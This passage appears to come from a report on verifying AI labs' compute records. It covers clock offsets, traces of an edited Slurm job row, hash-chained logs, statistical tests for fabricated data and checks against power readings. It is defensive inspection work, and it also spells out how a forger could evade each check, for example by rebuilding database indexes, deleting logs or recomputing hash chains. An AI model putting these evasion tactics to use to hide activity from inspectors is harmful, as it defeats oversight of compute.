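An AI lab's equivalent of the Grammarly timestamp would be a job record dated March that names a software version released in June. But many logs are plain text with few such details. Wright's later documents were also almost all in plain formats, and COPA argued that he chose these after seeing what Madden could find in other formats. With plain logs, an inspector has to rely more on comparing times across machines.

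### How machines keep time

A server's clock counts the vibrations of a quartz crystal, which always vibrates slightly too fast or too slow, at a rate that changes with temperature. An error of 20 parts per million is common and adds up to about 1.7 seconds a day.

To correct this drift, machines regularly ask a time server for the time, usually through the Network Time Protocol. The machine notes the time t₁ when it sends its request and t₄ when the answer arrives. The server notes the time t₂ when it receives the request and t₃ when it answers. The machine's clock is then behind the server's by

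offset = [(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2

Suppose a machine sends a request at 10.000 seconds by its own clock and gets the answer at 10.021, while the server's clock reads 12.010 when the request arrives and 12.011 when the answer leaves. The offset is the average of the differences between the two clocks' readings for each message, (2.010 + 1.990) / 2, so the machine's clock is 2 seconds slow. The formula is exact only if the request and the answer take equally long to travel. Machines usually correct a small error by running the clock slightly faster or slower for a while, and a large one by resetting it to the right time.

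In a well-run data center, this keeps servers within a few milliseconds of one another, and more precise protocols that use special hardware can reach a microsecond. But an electricity meter or an old storage controller may be off by seconds or minutes. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how intrusion detectors handle time, cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74 percent were within 10 seconds of a reference clock.

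An examiner therefore needs a limit on each clock's error before relying on the order of two timestamps. Event A certainly came before event B only if

t_B − t_A > δ_A + δ_B

where δ_A and δ_B are the largest errors that the two clocks could have. If the job log may be out by 1 second and the storage log by 3, a difference of 3 seconds does not establish which event came first. A difference of ten minutes does.

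### Events that have to happen in order

A job cannot start before somebody submits it, write output before it starts, or save step 2,000 of a training run before step 1,000. If the job log gives a start time of 14:00 but the storage log shows the job's first checkpoint at 11:30, and both clocks are accurate to within a few seconds, at least one record is wrong. The lab may have moved the start time to hide two and a half hours of computing, or attached the wrong checkpoint to the job. Scheduler job numbers normally rise with time, so a job dated March whose number falls among July's also needs an explanation.

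A careful forger can get all these orderings right and still get the clocks wrong. Suppose an inspector has one night's logs from the storage system, the scheduler and the power meter. When a job finishes, it writes its last file, the scheduler records the end, and power use falls, all within a fraction of a second. The scheduler's clock is 2 seconds behind the storage clock, and the meter's clock is 5 seconds ahead of the storage clock.

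| Job | Storage log: last file written | Job log: job ended | Meter: power fell | Job log minus storage | Meter minus storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:12:40 | 01:12:38 | 01:12:45 | −2 s | +5 s |
| 2 | 01:47:05 | 01:47:03 | 01:47:10 | −2 s | +5 s |
| 3 | 02:20:31 | 02:20:31 | 02:20:36 | 0 s | +5 s |
| 4 | 03:05:18 | 03:05:18 | 03:05:23 | 0 s | +5 s |
| 5 | 03:52:09 | 03:52:07 | 03:52:14 | −2 s | +5 s |
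| 6 | 04:30:44 | 04:30:42 | 04:30:49 | −2 s | +5 s |

The entries for jobs 3 and 4 are suspicious because they look too accurate for a slow scheduler clock. Somebody may have rewritten them later with end times from the storage log, without allowing for the clock's error. That error explains why, in the genuine entries, each job seems to end 2 seconds before it writes its last file. The third log, from the meter, helps locate the change. It keeps the same offset from the storage log all night, so the change is probably in the job log.

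Real offsets fluctuate, so the inspector would want many more jobs than six. A forger who had measured the offset could also subtract 2 seconds from each invented time. As Heinzl and Nissl warn, forged times can be consistent with one another. A lab that runs its own time server could shift all its clocks together, leaving every offset between them unchanged.

### Time anchors outside the lab

To detect a shift like that, an inspector needs time anchors, which are events whose time is known from an independent source. The email servers' timestamps served as anchors in Wright's case. Three other kinds of anchor could help with a lab's records, and they prove different things.

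A trusted timestamp service can date a commitment by adding the current time to the file's fingerprint and signing the result. This proves the file existed by then, but not when somebody first wrote it or whether its contents are true.

A digital certificate, which a computer uses to prove its identity or sign software, sets an earliest possible date for any signature that depends on it. If an outside authority issued the certificate in June, the signature cannot date from March of that year. For websites, public logs of new certificates provide a further check on the issue date. The start date in a certificate is less exact, because some authorities set it an hour or so early to allow for slow clocks. Certificates that the lab issues to its own machines are much weaker evidence, since the lab can choose their dates.

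Investigators can date a detailed power recording from small changes in the electricity grid's frequency. Alternating current nominally runs at 50 or 60 cycles a second, but the frequency constantly varies by a few hundredths of a cycle as supply and demand change. The pattern is nearly the same across a whole connected grid and is very unlikely to repeat closely over a long stretch. Forensic examiners have used it since the 2000s to date sound recordings that picked up mains hum. They slide the recording's frequency pattern along an archive of the grid's frequency to find the best match. The same comparison can reveal a cut, because the sections before and after it will match times in the archive that are not consecutive.

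This needs a meter that records the frequency or the electrical waveform, preferably for ten minutes or more at a time. Ordinary quarter-hourly energy readings contain no frequency pattern. A match also dates only the frequency data, so if the meter stores frequency and power in separate columns, somebody could put false power figures beside a genuine frequency record. A raw recording of voltage and current together would be harder to fake. If a site runs on its own generators, disconnected from the grid, its frequency will not match the grid's, which would at least reveal that it has another power supply.

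### Innocent reasons for clocks to disagree

Most mismatches in a data center will have nothing to do with forgery. Each common cause tends to leave its own pattern, and often another record that can confirm it:

| Cause | Typical pattern | Where to look for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Time zones or daylight saving | A constant difference, usually of whole hours, or a change of one hour in spring or autumn | The device's time settings |
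| Failed synchronization | A difference that grows steadily, then disappears at once | The synchronization log |
| Restart with a dead clock battery | A jump to a default date, such as January 1, 1970, until the next correction | The machine's restart record |
| Delayed delivery of log entries | Late arrival times but sensible event times | Records of a network fault |
| Moving files to new storage | Many unrelated files with the same new date | The maintenance ticket |

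An investigator can also check whether the explanation fits the size of the difference. If a lab blames ten days of failed synchronization for a 17-second difference, the implied drift is about 20 parts per million, which is believable. Ten days of ordinary drift would not explain a difference of 40 minutes.

A faulty clock also affects everything else it stamps. If the lab says the scheduler's clock was briefly correct when jobs 3 and 4 ended, the logins and error messages that the same machine recorded between those two times should also lack the 2-second delay.

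## A job record edited afterwards: traces in logs, databases and file systems

Editing a job record changes files and memory on the computers involved, and some of those changes last for weeks or months. They can help expose an edit that comparing timestamps would miss, such as one that changes only the job's stated purpose and leaves every timestamp correct.

This section follows a hypothetical case. In March, a lab trains an undeclared model on 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, using 720,000 accelerator-hours. In July, with an inspection approaching, an administrator edits the job's row in the cluster's accounting database to make it look like maintenance, changing the name, user and account but not the machines or times. The cluster runs Slurm, an open-source scheduler that the company SchedMD maintains.

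### The other tables

Slurm's administration tool could not have made this change. According to its manual, SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the tool can alter only a few fields of a job, mostly comments and labels, and cannot alter the name or the user. The administrator must have edited the database directly, so the edit is probably missing from Slurm's list of transactions.

Editing one row also leaves the other tables unchanged. Niflheim's *Slurm database*, a guide from the Technical University of Denmark, lists separate tables for job scripts, machine events, and hourly, daily and monthly usage. In the constructed case, the job would still be included in 720 hourly totals for the research team. The administrator could have Slurm recalculate them, but the new totals might then have modification dates from July.

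Slurm can also store the energy each step of a job used. Christiansen's *Commit f1ed6616*, a change to Slurm's code, includes a query that adds up these figures by job. At 700 watts per accelerator, the total here would be 504 megawatt-hours, a large amount for maintenance.

Real maintenance normally leaves records that relabeling a job does not create. Slurm's code for calculating usage, *mysql rollup*, handles machine events flagged as maintenance together with reservations, which set machines aside for a period, so an examiner would expect a reservation covering these machines in March. A missing reservation isn't conclusive, because technicians sometimes run stress tests as ordinary jobs, but few of those tests last 30 days.

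Each row has a database index number as well as a job number, and both normally rise with time. Editing a row in place changes neither. If the administrator had instead deleted the row and inserted a new one, the new row would have a March job number and a July index number, unless he or she set the index number by hand. A gap in the index numbers is weaker evidence, because databases also skip numbers when an insertion fails.

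Some clusters keep a second list of finished jobs in a text file or another database, with each job's name, user, machines and times. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* describes this as probably redundant, so a lot of labs won't have it. A second list would help an inspector because an administrator who edits the main record might forget to edit the second list too.

### What remains of the old row

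A database stores its rows in fixed-size blocks called pages. Deleting a row usually just marks its space in the page as free, and a changed row may overwrite only part of the old version. Old values can remain even longer in indexes, the sorted lists the database uses to find rows quickly.

In *Carving Database Storage to Detect and Trace Security Breaches* (2017), Wagner, Rasin and colleagues tested whether such remnants reveal changes missing from the log. In one test, which closely resembles the constructed case, they changed the name in one row of a 100,000-row MySQL table and removed the command from the log. MySQL had written the new row over the old one, but the new row was shorter, so 13 characters of the old row remained after it. The index on names still held the old name alongside the new one, and both pointed to the same row. Together, these remnants showed that somebody had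 changed the name and what the old name was.

Deletions were harder to attribute. The researchers deleted ten rows with a logged command and two more with a command they hid from the log. Their program recovered all 12 rows but flagged only one of the two hidden deletions, because the other row also matched the logged command. In an Oracle database, a deleted row survived two rounds of 30 ordinary deletions and insertions before the third overwrote it. Even then, the indexes held enough old values to reconstruct part of the row.

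The 2017 tests assumed that the attacker used the database software. A system administrator can also bypass it and edit the files directly. For *Detecting Database File Tampering through Page Carving* (2018), Wagner, Rasin and colleagues did this to a 2.4 GB PostgreSQL table, then compared the table with its indexes:

| Change to the table | Records affected | Records detected |
|---|---|---|
| Added a record | 5 | 5 |
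| Changed a value | 41 | 40 with an ordinary index, 41 with an index of hashed values |
| Erased a record | 3,085 | 3,085 |

The ordinary index did not reveal one altered value because the researchers had raised it by one in both the table and the index, and the index was still in the correct order.

These rates come from small tests on databases that the researchers had altered themselves, with suitable indexes in place. The comparison works only for indexed columns. If Slurm's job table had an index on the account but not on the job's name, the comparison could reveal the changed account but not the changed name. Rebuilding an index, which administrators also do for good reasons, can destroy the evidence. After a rebuild, Oracle's files still contained the whole old index, MySQL's contained two of its five main pages, and PostgreSQL's contained none of it.

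### Transaction logs and memory

Databases write each change to a transaction log before they update the table, so that they can recover from a crash. MySQL reuses the space in this log. SchedMD's recommended minimum is about 1 GiB, which a database that writes 10 GiB of changes a day would fill in under two and a half hours. MySQL also has a binary log, which other servers can use to copy its changes. This could contain the July edit and its time, but a database administrator can turn it off or delete its files. The files are numbered consecutively and routine deletion starts with the oldest, so it wouldn't explain a missing file in the middle.

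If the administrator turned the logs off, the edit may still be in the database's memory. *MemTraceDB* (Nissan, 2025) recovered users' recent commands from snapshots of MySQL's memory and found that the list of commands held there has room for about 9,997. At ten commands a second, the edit would drop off the list after about 17 minutes. An inspector would need to arrive within that time or have arranged for regular snapshots.

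### Machines, monitoring and files

The job ran on 125 machines with eight accelerators each. Slurm's software on each machine normally logs the jobs it starts, and the operating system logs errors and restarts. To remove the job from these logs, someone would have to edit 125 sets of files, as well as the copies on a central log server if the lab has one. A script could make these edits quickly, but the log server may have a different administrator.

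Monitoring software also samples each accelerator's load, temperature and memory use. Sampling every 30 seconds would have produced 86.4 million load readings during the job. Steady high load on all 1,000 accelerators, with short pauses while the job saved checkpoints, would look like training rather than maintenance, which usually involves restarts and idle machines.

File times are less helpful for the database, because the job table's file changes whenever Slurm records another job. They are more useful for text logs that nobody should have touched since March. Linux stores one time for the last change to a file's contents and another for the last change to its contents or properties. Users can set the first to any date, but the system sets the second from its clock. If the second time on a March log is in July, an examiner should ask why. These times can be too coarse to put rapid changes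 in order. *Themis* (2026), a study of file systems, reports that four quick updates to a file produced only one distinct time.

A file's position on the disk can help date it when its timestamp is unreliable. *Forensic Analysis of the HackRF One with PortaPack Mayhem Firmware* (2026) examines a memory card from a portable radio whose date moved forward by a day each time it started. The radio stored each new file just after the space it had last used. Some recordings were stored immediately before a file that a computer had written on September 17, 2024, so they had to be older than that file. Two recordings occupied space that had belonged to a file copied on August 23 and later deleted, so they must have been made after the deletion. This method might work on a single server's disk, but it is less likely to work on a cluster's main storage, which spreads files over many disks and constantly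 reuses space.

A storage snapshot from June would still contain the original row. A replica, a live second copy of the database, is less useful because it normally copies the false edit within seconds. Slurm's backup accounting server doesn't provide a second copy, because SchedMD specifies that it should use the same database as the main server.

The traces disappear at very different speeds:

| Trace | How long it usually lasts | Who could remove it |
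|---|---|---|
| Recent commands in memory | Minutes to hours | Anyone who can restart the database |
| Reused transaction log | Hours to days | Database administrator |
| MySQL's binary log | 30 days by default in recent versions | Database administrator |
| Parts of old rows | Until new data overwrites them | Database administrator |
| Old index values | Often until someone rebuilds the index | Database administrator |
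| Logs on each machine | Often about a month | Administrator of the machine |
| Monitoring samples | 15 days by default in Prometheus, a common program; averages often last longer | Monitoring administrator |
| File times | Until the next change to the file | Administrator of the machine |
| Storage snapshots | Often days or weeks | Storage administrator |
| Slurm's usage totals | Indefinitely by default | Database administrator |

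By July, the monitoring samples and machine logs from March may be gone, but traces of the edit are still recent. An inspector should therefore start by copying the database's memory and transaction logs, before anyone restarts the database, and collect the usage totals later.

### Routine deletion and repair

Most missing records have an ordinary explanation. According to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, Slurm deletes job records only if an administrator sets an age limit, and archives them only if configured to. The limit applies to every job, so routine deletion leaves a clean cutoff date. If one job is missing from an otherwise complete month, the age limit can't be the reason. Slurm has a separate limit for usage totals, so they may outlast the individual job records.

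Job scripts may disappear earlier. Ole (2025), in *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table*, asked SchedMD for a way to delete them separately, partly because other sites had reported upgrades that took many hours. Slurm added this option in version 26.05 (Ole, *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*). A missing script is therefore weak evidence by itself. Its absence would be more suspicious if the lab had introduced the age limit shortly after learning of the inspection, so an inspector should ask for older copies of the settings.

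A legitimate repair can erase a job's running time. If Slurm loses track of a job, the job's record may stay open after it ends. The repair tool closes the record by setting the end time to the latest of the job's submission, eligibility and start times. A job that ran for 30 days could then appear to have a running time of zero. But this repair doesn't change the job's name or account, so it could not explain the July edit.

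Usage totals can also be wrong. *slurm accounting schema* (James, 2017) describes jobs that had lost their link to an account, so the summaries understated users' computing. In a 2019 support case about missing accounting data, SchedMD suspected a fault in the process that calculates the totals. Errors like these usually affect many unrelated jobs, so a general fault is a less likely explanation if only one large job disagrees with the totals.

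Moving the database to a new server is harder to judge. Exporting the rows and loading them again creates new pages and indexes, so any remnants of old rows stay on the old server. The lab should have a maintenance ticket for the move, and it may still have the old disks. Log rotation, which regularly renames, compresses and deletes old logs, also changes file times, but it should follow a schedule and affect every log of the same kind.

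### Hash-chained logs

Instead of searching for remnants, an inspector could require a log that makes later edits detectable. In a hash-chained log, each entry gets a fingerprint like the one in a commitment, except that it also depends on the previous entry's:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is entry i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, and H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. Changing one entry changes its fingerprint and all later fingerprints.

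Anyone who controls the whole chain can change an entry and recalculate the fingerprints so that the chain is consistent again. If the job were entry 40,000 in a log of 90,000, the administrator would need 50,001 new fingerprints, which an ordinary computer can produce in about a second or less. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, acknowledges that the system's own log has this weakness and that cutting entries off the end also leaves a valid chain. To detect either change, someone outside must hold an earlier fingerprint and the number of entries at that time.

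In *Tamper Detection in Audit Logs*, Snodgrass, Yao and Collberg (2004) built a database system that hashes the contents of a table and periodically, for example at midnight, sends the latest fingerprint to an outside notary. The notary sees none of the underlying data. In tests with up to 4 million simulated bank accounts, the system added 9 to 16 percent to running time, and checking the log took less than 1 percent of the time needed to create it. They did not measure a detection rate. Detection depends on a secure hash function and an honest notary.

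In the constructed case, a fingerprint notarized in April would expose the July edit but would not identify the altered row, because a mismatch shows only that something in the period has changed. *Forensic Analysis of Database Tampering* (Pavlou and Snodgrass, 2008) describes methods for working out when the tampering happened and which data it affected. An administrator could still rewrite entries made since the last notarized fingerprint without being detected, so more frequent notarization leaves less time to do this.

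*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect a log with a secret key that changes after every entry. The logging machine derives each new key from the old one, then destroys the old one. An intruder who later takes over the machine can't recreate the earlier keys, so a trusted machine that holds the first key can detect changes to earlier entries. This works well against a break-in but much less well against the lab itself, which could have copied the first key when it set up the logging machine.

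Snodgrass and colleagues likewise assume that the system was trustworthy until someone broke into it. An AI lab might have been dishonest from the start, in which case the chain, like a backup, would preserve a false label entered in March.

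## A fabricated insurance dataset: statistical tests for invented numbers, applied to job logs

If an entry was false from the start, an examiner has no older version to recover but can still test its numbers, because invented numbers often lack patterns that real ones have. One of the clearest examples comes from a study of honesty.

In 2012 five researchers reported an experiment with a car insurer, The Hartford. Customers had to give their current odometer readings and sign a promise that the information was true. Those who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 2,400 miles (10 percent) more than those who signed at the bottom. Drivers can have a financial reason to understate their mileage, so the result suggested that signing first made people more honest.

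Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, failed to reproduce the effect in new experiments and posted the original data file, which covered 13,488 policies. A group of anonymous researchers analyzed the file and concluded that somebody had fabricated much of the data. They published their analysis in 2021 with Data Colada, a blog on research methods and fraud by Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson.

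### Even mileages, no rounding and two fonts

The study calculated the miles each car had driven by subtracting the insurer's earlier odometer reading from the later one. In real data, most people drive a moderate distance and only a few drive very little or very far. In this file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common. For the first car on each policy, 1,313 customers had driven between 40,000 and 45,000 miles and 1,339 between 45,000 and 50,000, but none had driven farther. A spreadsheet's random number function, set to a maximum of 50,000, produces this pattern.

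The new readings also contained no more round numbers than chance would produce. The earlier readings contained a lot of them, as you'd expect, since many people write down 17,500 when the odometer reads 17,498.

The third sign was in the earlier readings. For the first car, half of them (6,744) were in the font Calibri and half were in Cambria. Calibri rows tended to have a Cambria "twin" with slightly higher mileage. For example, each of the 22 Calibri policies that listed four cars had a twin whose four readings were all higher by less than 1,000 miles. The Cambria readings showed no rounding either. Data Colada inferred that somebody had copied the Calibri rows and added a random number of up to 1,000 to each reading, which would have disguised the copying and removed the round numbers.

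The Hartford, the insurer, later said its own copy of the data showed that it had supplied only about 3,700 policies, according to Fountain (2023), in *Did an honesty researcher fabricate data?* Removing the Cambria twins from the file leaves 6,744. If the company is right, about 3,000 of those are also unexplained. The statistical tests had shown that the file was false but had not singled out these policies, so the insurer's record was needed to show how much of it was false.

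Neither source identifies who fabricated the data. Dan Ariely, the co-author who obtained the data, said his only involvement with it was getting the file from the insurer. The insurer said somebody had manipulated its data and added fabricated data to it.

### First digits and Benford's law

Auditors have a well-known test for invented amounts. In many collections of real numbers, the first digit is much more often 1 than 9. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers whose first digit is d:

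P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This comes to 30.1 percent for 1, 17.6 percent for 2 and 4.6 percent for 9. Growth by a constant percentage is one reason for the pattern. An amount that grows by 10 percent a year takes more than seven years to get from 100 to 200 but about one year to get from 900 to 1,000, so its first digit is 1 for far longer than it is 9.

Many honest datasets don't follow Benford's Law. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) warns about short datasets and data with specific constraints. A maximum can be such a constraint. *Intuitive Considerations Clarifying the Origin and Applicability of the Benford Law* (2015) points out, for example, that if every whole number from 1 to 999 is equally likely, each first digit appears one time in nine.

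Hill (2020), in *A Widespread Error in the Use of Benford's Law*, proves that numbers spanning only a factor of ten can follow the law, although fact-checkers and mathematicians have often stated that they must span several orders of magnitude. Numbers with a smaller range cannot follow it, because some leading digits never appear. A wide range doesn't guarantee that the law will hold, since evenly distributed numbers don't follow it over any range.

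The insurance mileages would have failed a Benford test badly. They were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000, so about 22 percent would start with each of the digits 1 to 4 and only about 2 percent with each of the digits 5 to 9. But genuine mileages might have failed too, since most drivers cover moderate distances. The failure would therefore have been little evidence of fabrication unless we knew how genuine mileages are distributed.

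Genuine run times in a job log can depart from Benford's law for first digits because schedulers stop jobs that reach their time limit. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) found that 34 percent of 7,399 jobs on a university cluster ended this way. If all of these had a 24-hour limit (86,400 seconds) and the other run times followed Benford's law perfectly, about 37 percent of all run times in seconds would start with an 8, compared with the 5 percent that the law predicts. In minutes, the limit is 1,440, so the excess would move to the digit 1. Data that follow Benford's law do so in any unit, so a pattern that moves like this suggests a time limit rather than forgery.

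### Last digits and repeated rows

Last digits are less sensitive to limits. If a computer measures run times in seconds and most jobs last at least several minutes, each final digit should appear about 10 percent of the time. The usual way to test this is the chi-squared statistic,

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

where O is how often a digit appears, E is how often it should appear, and the sum covers all ten digits. Suppose an examiner has 1,000 run times, so E is 100. If 150 end in 7, 50 end in 0 and every other digit appears 100 times, χ² is 25 + 25 = 50. Chance alone would produce a value above 27.9 only one time in a thousand.

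The examiner first has to exclude jobs that reached their time limit, because limits are usually round numbers. The digits to expect also depend on whether a person or a machine produced the field. People choose time limits, so a column of requested limits such as 17,498 seconds would be odd, like the unrounded odometer readings. A measured run time of 17,498 seconds is normal, and a column of round run times would need explaining. Numbers from a random generator will pass the last-digit test for run times but will lack the rounding expected in requested limits.

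Repeated rows are harder to interpret in a job log than in a survey, because researchers often submit the same program many times with small changes and software restarts failed jobs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examined 12 chains of automatic restarts, totaling 73 attempts, on a cluster of 504 accelerators. Half of the intervals between attempts were 10 to 11 minutes long. A simple test for duplicates would flag these honest entries.

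A repeated sequence of run times is better evidence than a single match. Suppose a lab fills an empty week by copying 20 consecutive jobs from an earlier week and changing the dates. Two unrelated jobs may well have the same run time to the second, but 20 jobs in a row are extremely unlikely to match another 20 in the same order. If the forger added a few random seconds to each run time, the examiner could look for near matches, as Data Colada did with the mileages.

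### Relations between columns

A forger who gets each column right can still get the relations between them wrong. In 2026 the Data Colada authors found this in another study co-authored by Ariely, a 2002 paper on deadlines and procrastination. In one experiment, 60 participants had supposedly proofread three similar documents. People who do well on one such task usually do well on the next. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, measured this with correlations, where 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly and 0 means that they show no such relation:

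| Relation | When others repeated the experiment | In the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections on one document and another | 0.74 to 0.90 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Reported minutes on one document and another | 0.79 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.17 |

The file also had simpler signs of fabrication. In one group of 20 participants, 18 had the same scores on all three documents as another participant whose identification number was exactly ten away. Only about 12 percent of the reported minutes were round numbers, compared with 85 percent in the repeat experiment.

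Another experiment in the same paper compared students' grades in two sections of a course. In one section, each final grade was a simple average of five components, with everyone given full marks for participation. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, applied the same rule to the other section. The rule reproduced 36 of the 49 final grades exactly, but the other 13 differed by whole numbers such as 10 or 20 points. Twelve of those 13 differences favored the original paper's hypothesis.

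The changes left the section's average at 85.76, so comparing averages would not have revealed them. An older copy again provided confirmation, as a 2001 draft of the paper reported a statistical result that can be reproduced with the recalculated grades but not the altered ones. Ariely said the records he still had were not enough to answer the questions about the data. The journal has since retracted the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*.

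An examiner can recalculate the figures in a job log in the same way. The end time minus the start time should equal the run time, and the run time multiplied by the number of accelerators should equal the accelerator-hours charged to the team. No two jobs should occupy the same accelerator at once, unless the lab allows sharing.

Waiting times may reveal a deleted job. Suppose a lab removes a job that held 1,000 accelerators for 30 days. The log will then seem to show 1,000 idle accelerators while other jobs waited in the queue. This can also happen for honest reasons, such as broken machines. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports that four clusters belonging to the Chinese company SenseTime had long queues alongside unused accelerators because each team had its own fixed share. The examiner would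 therefore have to check whether the waiting jobs were allowed to use the idle machines.

In 2019 *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* compared 21 presumably genuine datasets from a standard psychological task with 28 that participants had fabricated. Digit tests did no better than chance. Tests that checked relations between variables, the amount of variation or implausibly large effects performed fairly well to excellently. The samples were small, and inventing a psychology dataset isn't the same as inventing a job log. But the ranking will probably be similar for job logs, because a digit test checks only one column at a time, while a forger has to get every relation between columns right at once.

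### What real job logs look like

The study recommends comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same subject. Several organizations have published statistics from their clusters that show what a genuine log might contain.

Most jobs are short, but a few are very long. SenseTime's clusters ran 3.36 million jobs in six months of 2020. The 1.58 million that used accelerators had a median run time of 206 seconds but an average of 6,652 seconds, nearly two hours, because some ran for weeks. A forger who generated run times around a typical value would leave out both the very short jobs and the very long ones.

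Job sizes are just as uneven. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-accelerator cluster in Japan used by a single language-model project. Single-machine jobs made up 76.9 percent of all jobs but used 1.8 percent of the accelerator time. Jobs on 17 or more machines made up 3.3 percent of all jobs and used 73.3 percent of the time.

Many jobs in genuine logs also fail or are cancelled. On the Japanese cluster, 16.9 percent of jobs failed, but they used only 0.3 percent of the accelerator time, since most failed early. Jobs that users cancelled took up 73.5 percent of the time. Researchers often set a training run to continue for longer than necessary and stop it once the model no longer improves. At SenseTime, Hu and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of jobs using 64 or more accelerators ran to completion. A log in which nearly every large training run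 finishes as planned would therefore look suspicious.

People's working hours affect the log too. SenseTime's users submitted the fewest jobs at night and slightly fewer around noon and 6 pm. Accelerator use fell by only 5 to 8 percent at night because long jobs kept running. *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (2024) reports that machine-learning jobs at another data center mostly failed between 8 am and 5 pm. If a forger spread submission times evenly over the day, a third would fall between midnight and 8 am. Logs should also have a weekly cycle where staff take weekends off. But AI agents can submit jobs at any hour, so a lab that relies on them may have only weak cycles, and the published figures may already be a poor guide.

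Hardware trouble tends to involve the same few machines. Over 73 days, Lablup's operators excluded some machines from large training jobs, and 3 of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the exclusions. If the exclusions had been spread evenly, any three machines would have accounted for about 5 percent. Operators also excluded machines that were slow or that they merely distrusted, so exclusions are only a rough measure of hardware faults. Still, a forger who assigned failures to machines at random would probably spread them too evenly.

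Clusters also differ a lot. A third of jobs on the university cluster reached their time limit, but Hu and colleagues say this was very rare at SenseTime. An inspector should therefore compare a lab's log mainly with the same lab's earlier logs. Those could be false too, so they should ideally come from a period that outsiders observed.

### Matching the test to the field

| Field | What an examiner can test | Tests to avoid |
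|---|---|---|
| Submission time | Daily and weekly cycles, compared with the lab's past | Any test that expects an even spread |
| Requested time limit | Whether people's usual round numbers appear | Benford's law; even last digits |
| Run time | Last digits in seconds, after removing jobs stopped at a limit; the mix of short and long jobs | Benford's law |
| Number of accelerators | Whether the sizes suit the team and the machines | All digit tests, since most jobs use one accelerator or a power of two |
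| Machines used | Overlapping jobs; whether failures concentrate on a few machines | Digit tests, since machine numbers are only labels |
| How the job ended | Relation to size and run time | Digit tests, since the field contains no numbers |
| Accelerator-hours | Recalculation from other fields | Benford's law, because run-time limits affect this field too |
| Data written | Relation to run time and type of job; perhaps Benford's law | Benford's law, unless honest logs from the same cluster follow it |

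The job's stated purpose is missing from the table because it contains no number to test, but an inspector can still check it against the job's other fields. Hu and colleagues found that a job's name, user and number of accelerators help predict how long it will run, and used this to schedule jobs. An inspector could use a similar prediction to find jobs that don't fit their stated purpose. If a lab's maintenance jobs normally last 20 minutes on one machine, a maintenance job that occupies 125 machines for 30 days will stand out.

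### A thousand false alarms

Large clusters run so many jobs that even a very accurate test will flag many honest ones. A test that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest jobs would raise 1,000 false alarms in a log of one million. At SenseTime's rate, a log would reach that size in about eight weeks. *BootSeer* (2025) counted more than 28,000 jobs in one week on one cluster of a large organization, and at that rate, a log would reach a million in about 36 weeks.

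Whether a flag is worth pursuing depends on how rare forged entries are. The share of flags that point to real forgeries is

cF / (cF + aH)

where F is the number of forged entries, c the chance of catching each one, H the number of honest entries and a the false-alarm rate. If the log contains 10 forged entries and the test catches 90 percent of them, it will flag 9 forgeries and 1,000 honest jobs. Fewer than 1 in 100 flags will be correct. At an hour per flag, one inspector would need about 25 working weeks to go through them.

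Adding tests can make this worse. If an inspector runs 20 unrelated tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, and investigates every job that fails any of them, the tests will produce nearly 20,000 false alarms. Investigating only jobs that fail two tests works much better. With two independent tests as accurate as the first, about one honest job and eight forged ones would fail both. Real tests are rarely independent, though. For example, a debugging job that crashes after two seconds may fail several tests at once.

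Starting with the large jobs also helps. If a log of a million jobs had the same mix as the Japanese cluster's, about 33,000 jobs would use 17 or more machines, and these would account for most of the accelerator time. The test would wrongly flag only 33 of them. The inspector could then compare each flagged job with other records, such as power readings. But checking only the large jobs would miss a violation of a ban if the lab had split its undeclared research into thousands of small experiments.

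Tests of a whole column, such as those based on Benford's law, produce one result for the entire log, so they can easily miss a small number of forgeries. In *The Problem Of False Negative Results In The Use Of Digit Analysis*, Linville had graduate students create suspicious data and found that digit tests failed to detect it unless it made up more than about 10 percent of the total. In a log of a million jobs, that would be about 100,000 false entries, but a lab hiding one large run may need to falsify only one.

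Testing smaller parts of the log can partly solve this problem. Suppose a lab invents 5,000 jobs for a customer that does not exist. These are only 0.5 percent of the log but all of that customer's jobs, so an inspector who tests each account separately is much more likely to notice them. However, with 1,000 accounts and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, one honest account will fail on average. A careful forger could still copy a real customer's patterns or have an AI model generate entries designed to pass the tests.

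## Job logs against electricity and network traffic

Forging a job log doesn't change how much electricity the machines drew, even if the log passes every statistical test. An inspector can calculate from the log how much electricity the cluster should have used and compare the result with a meter reading.

### Predicting power from the job log

The job log gives the number of busy and idle accelerators at any moment. The inspector multiplies each number by the power that one such accelerator draws, adds any other equipment, and allows for cooling and electrical losses:

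P = c × (n₁ × b + n₂ × i + E)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of busy and idle accelerators, b is the power each busy one draws, i is the power each idle one draws, E is the power other equipment draws, and c is a factor for cooling and losses (1.2 if they add 20 percent).

Suppose a lab has 20,000 accelerators. Each draws 1.2 kW when busy and 0.24 kW when idle, including its share of the servers, switches and storage, so E is zero. The meter covers only the computing halls, so c is 1. If the job log shows 70 percent of the accelerators busy, the halls should use

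14,000 × 1.2 kW + 6,000 × 0.24 kW = 18.24 MW

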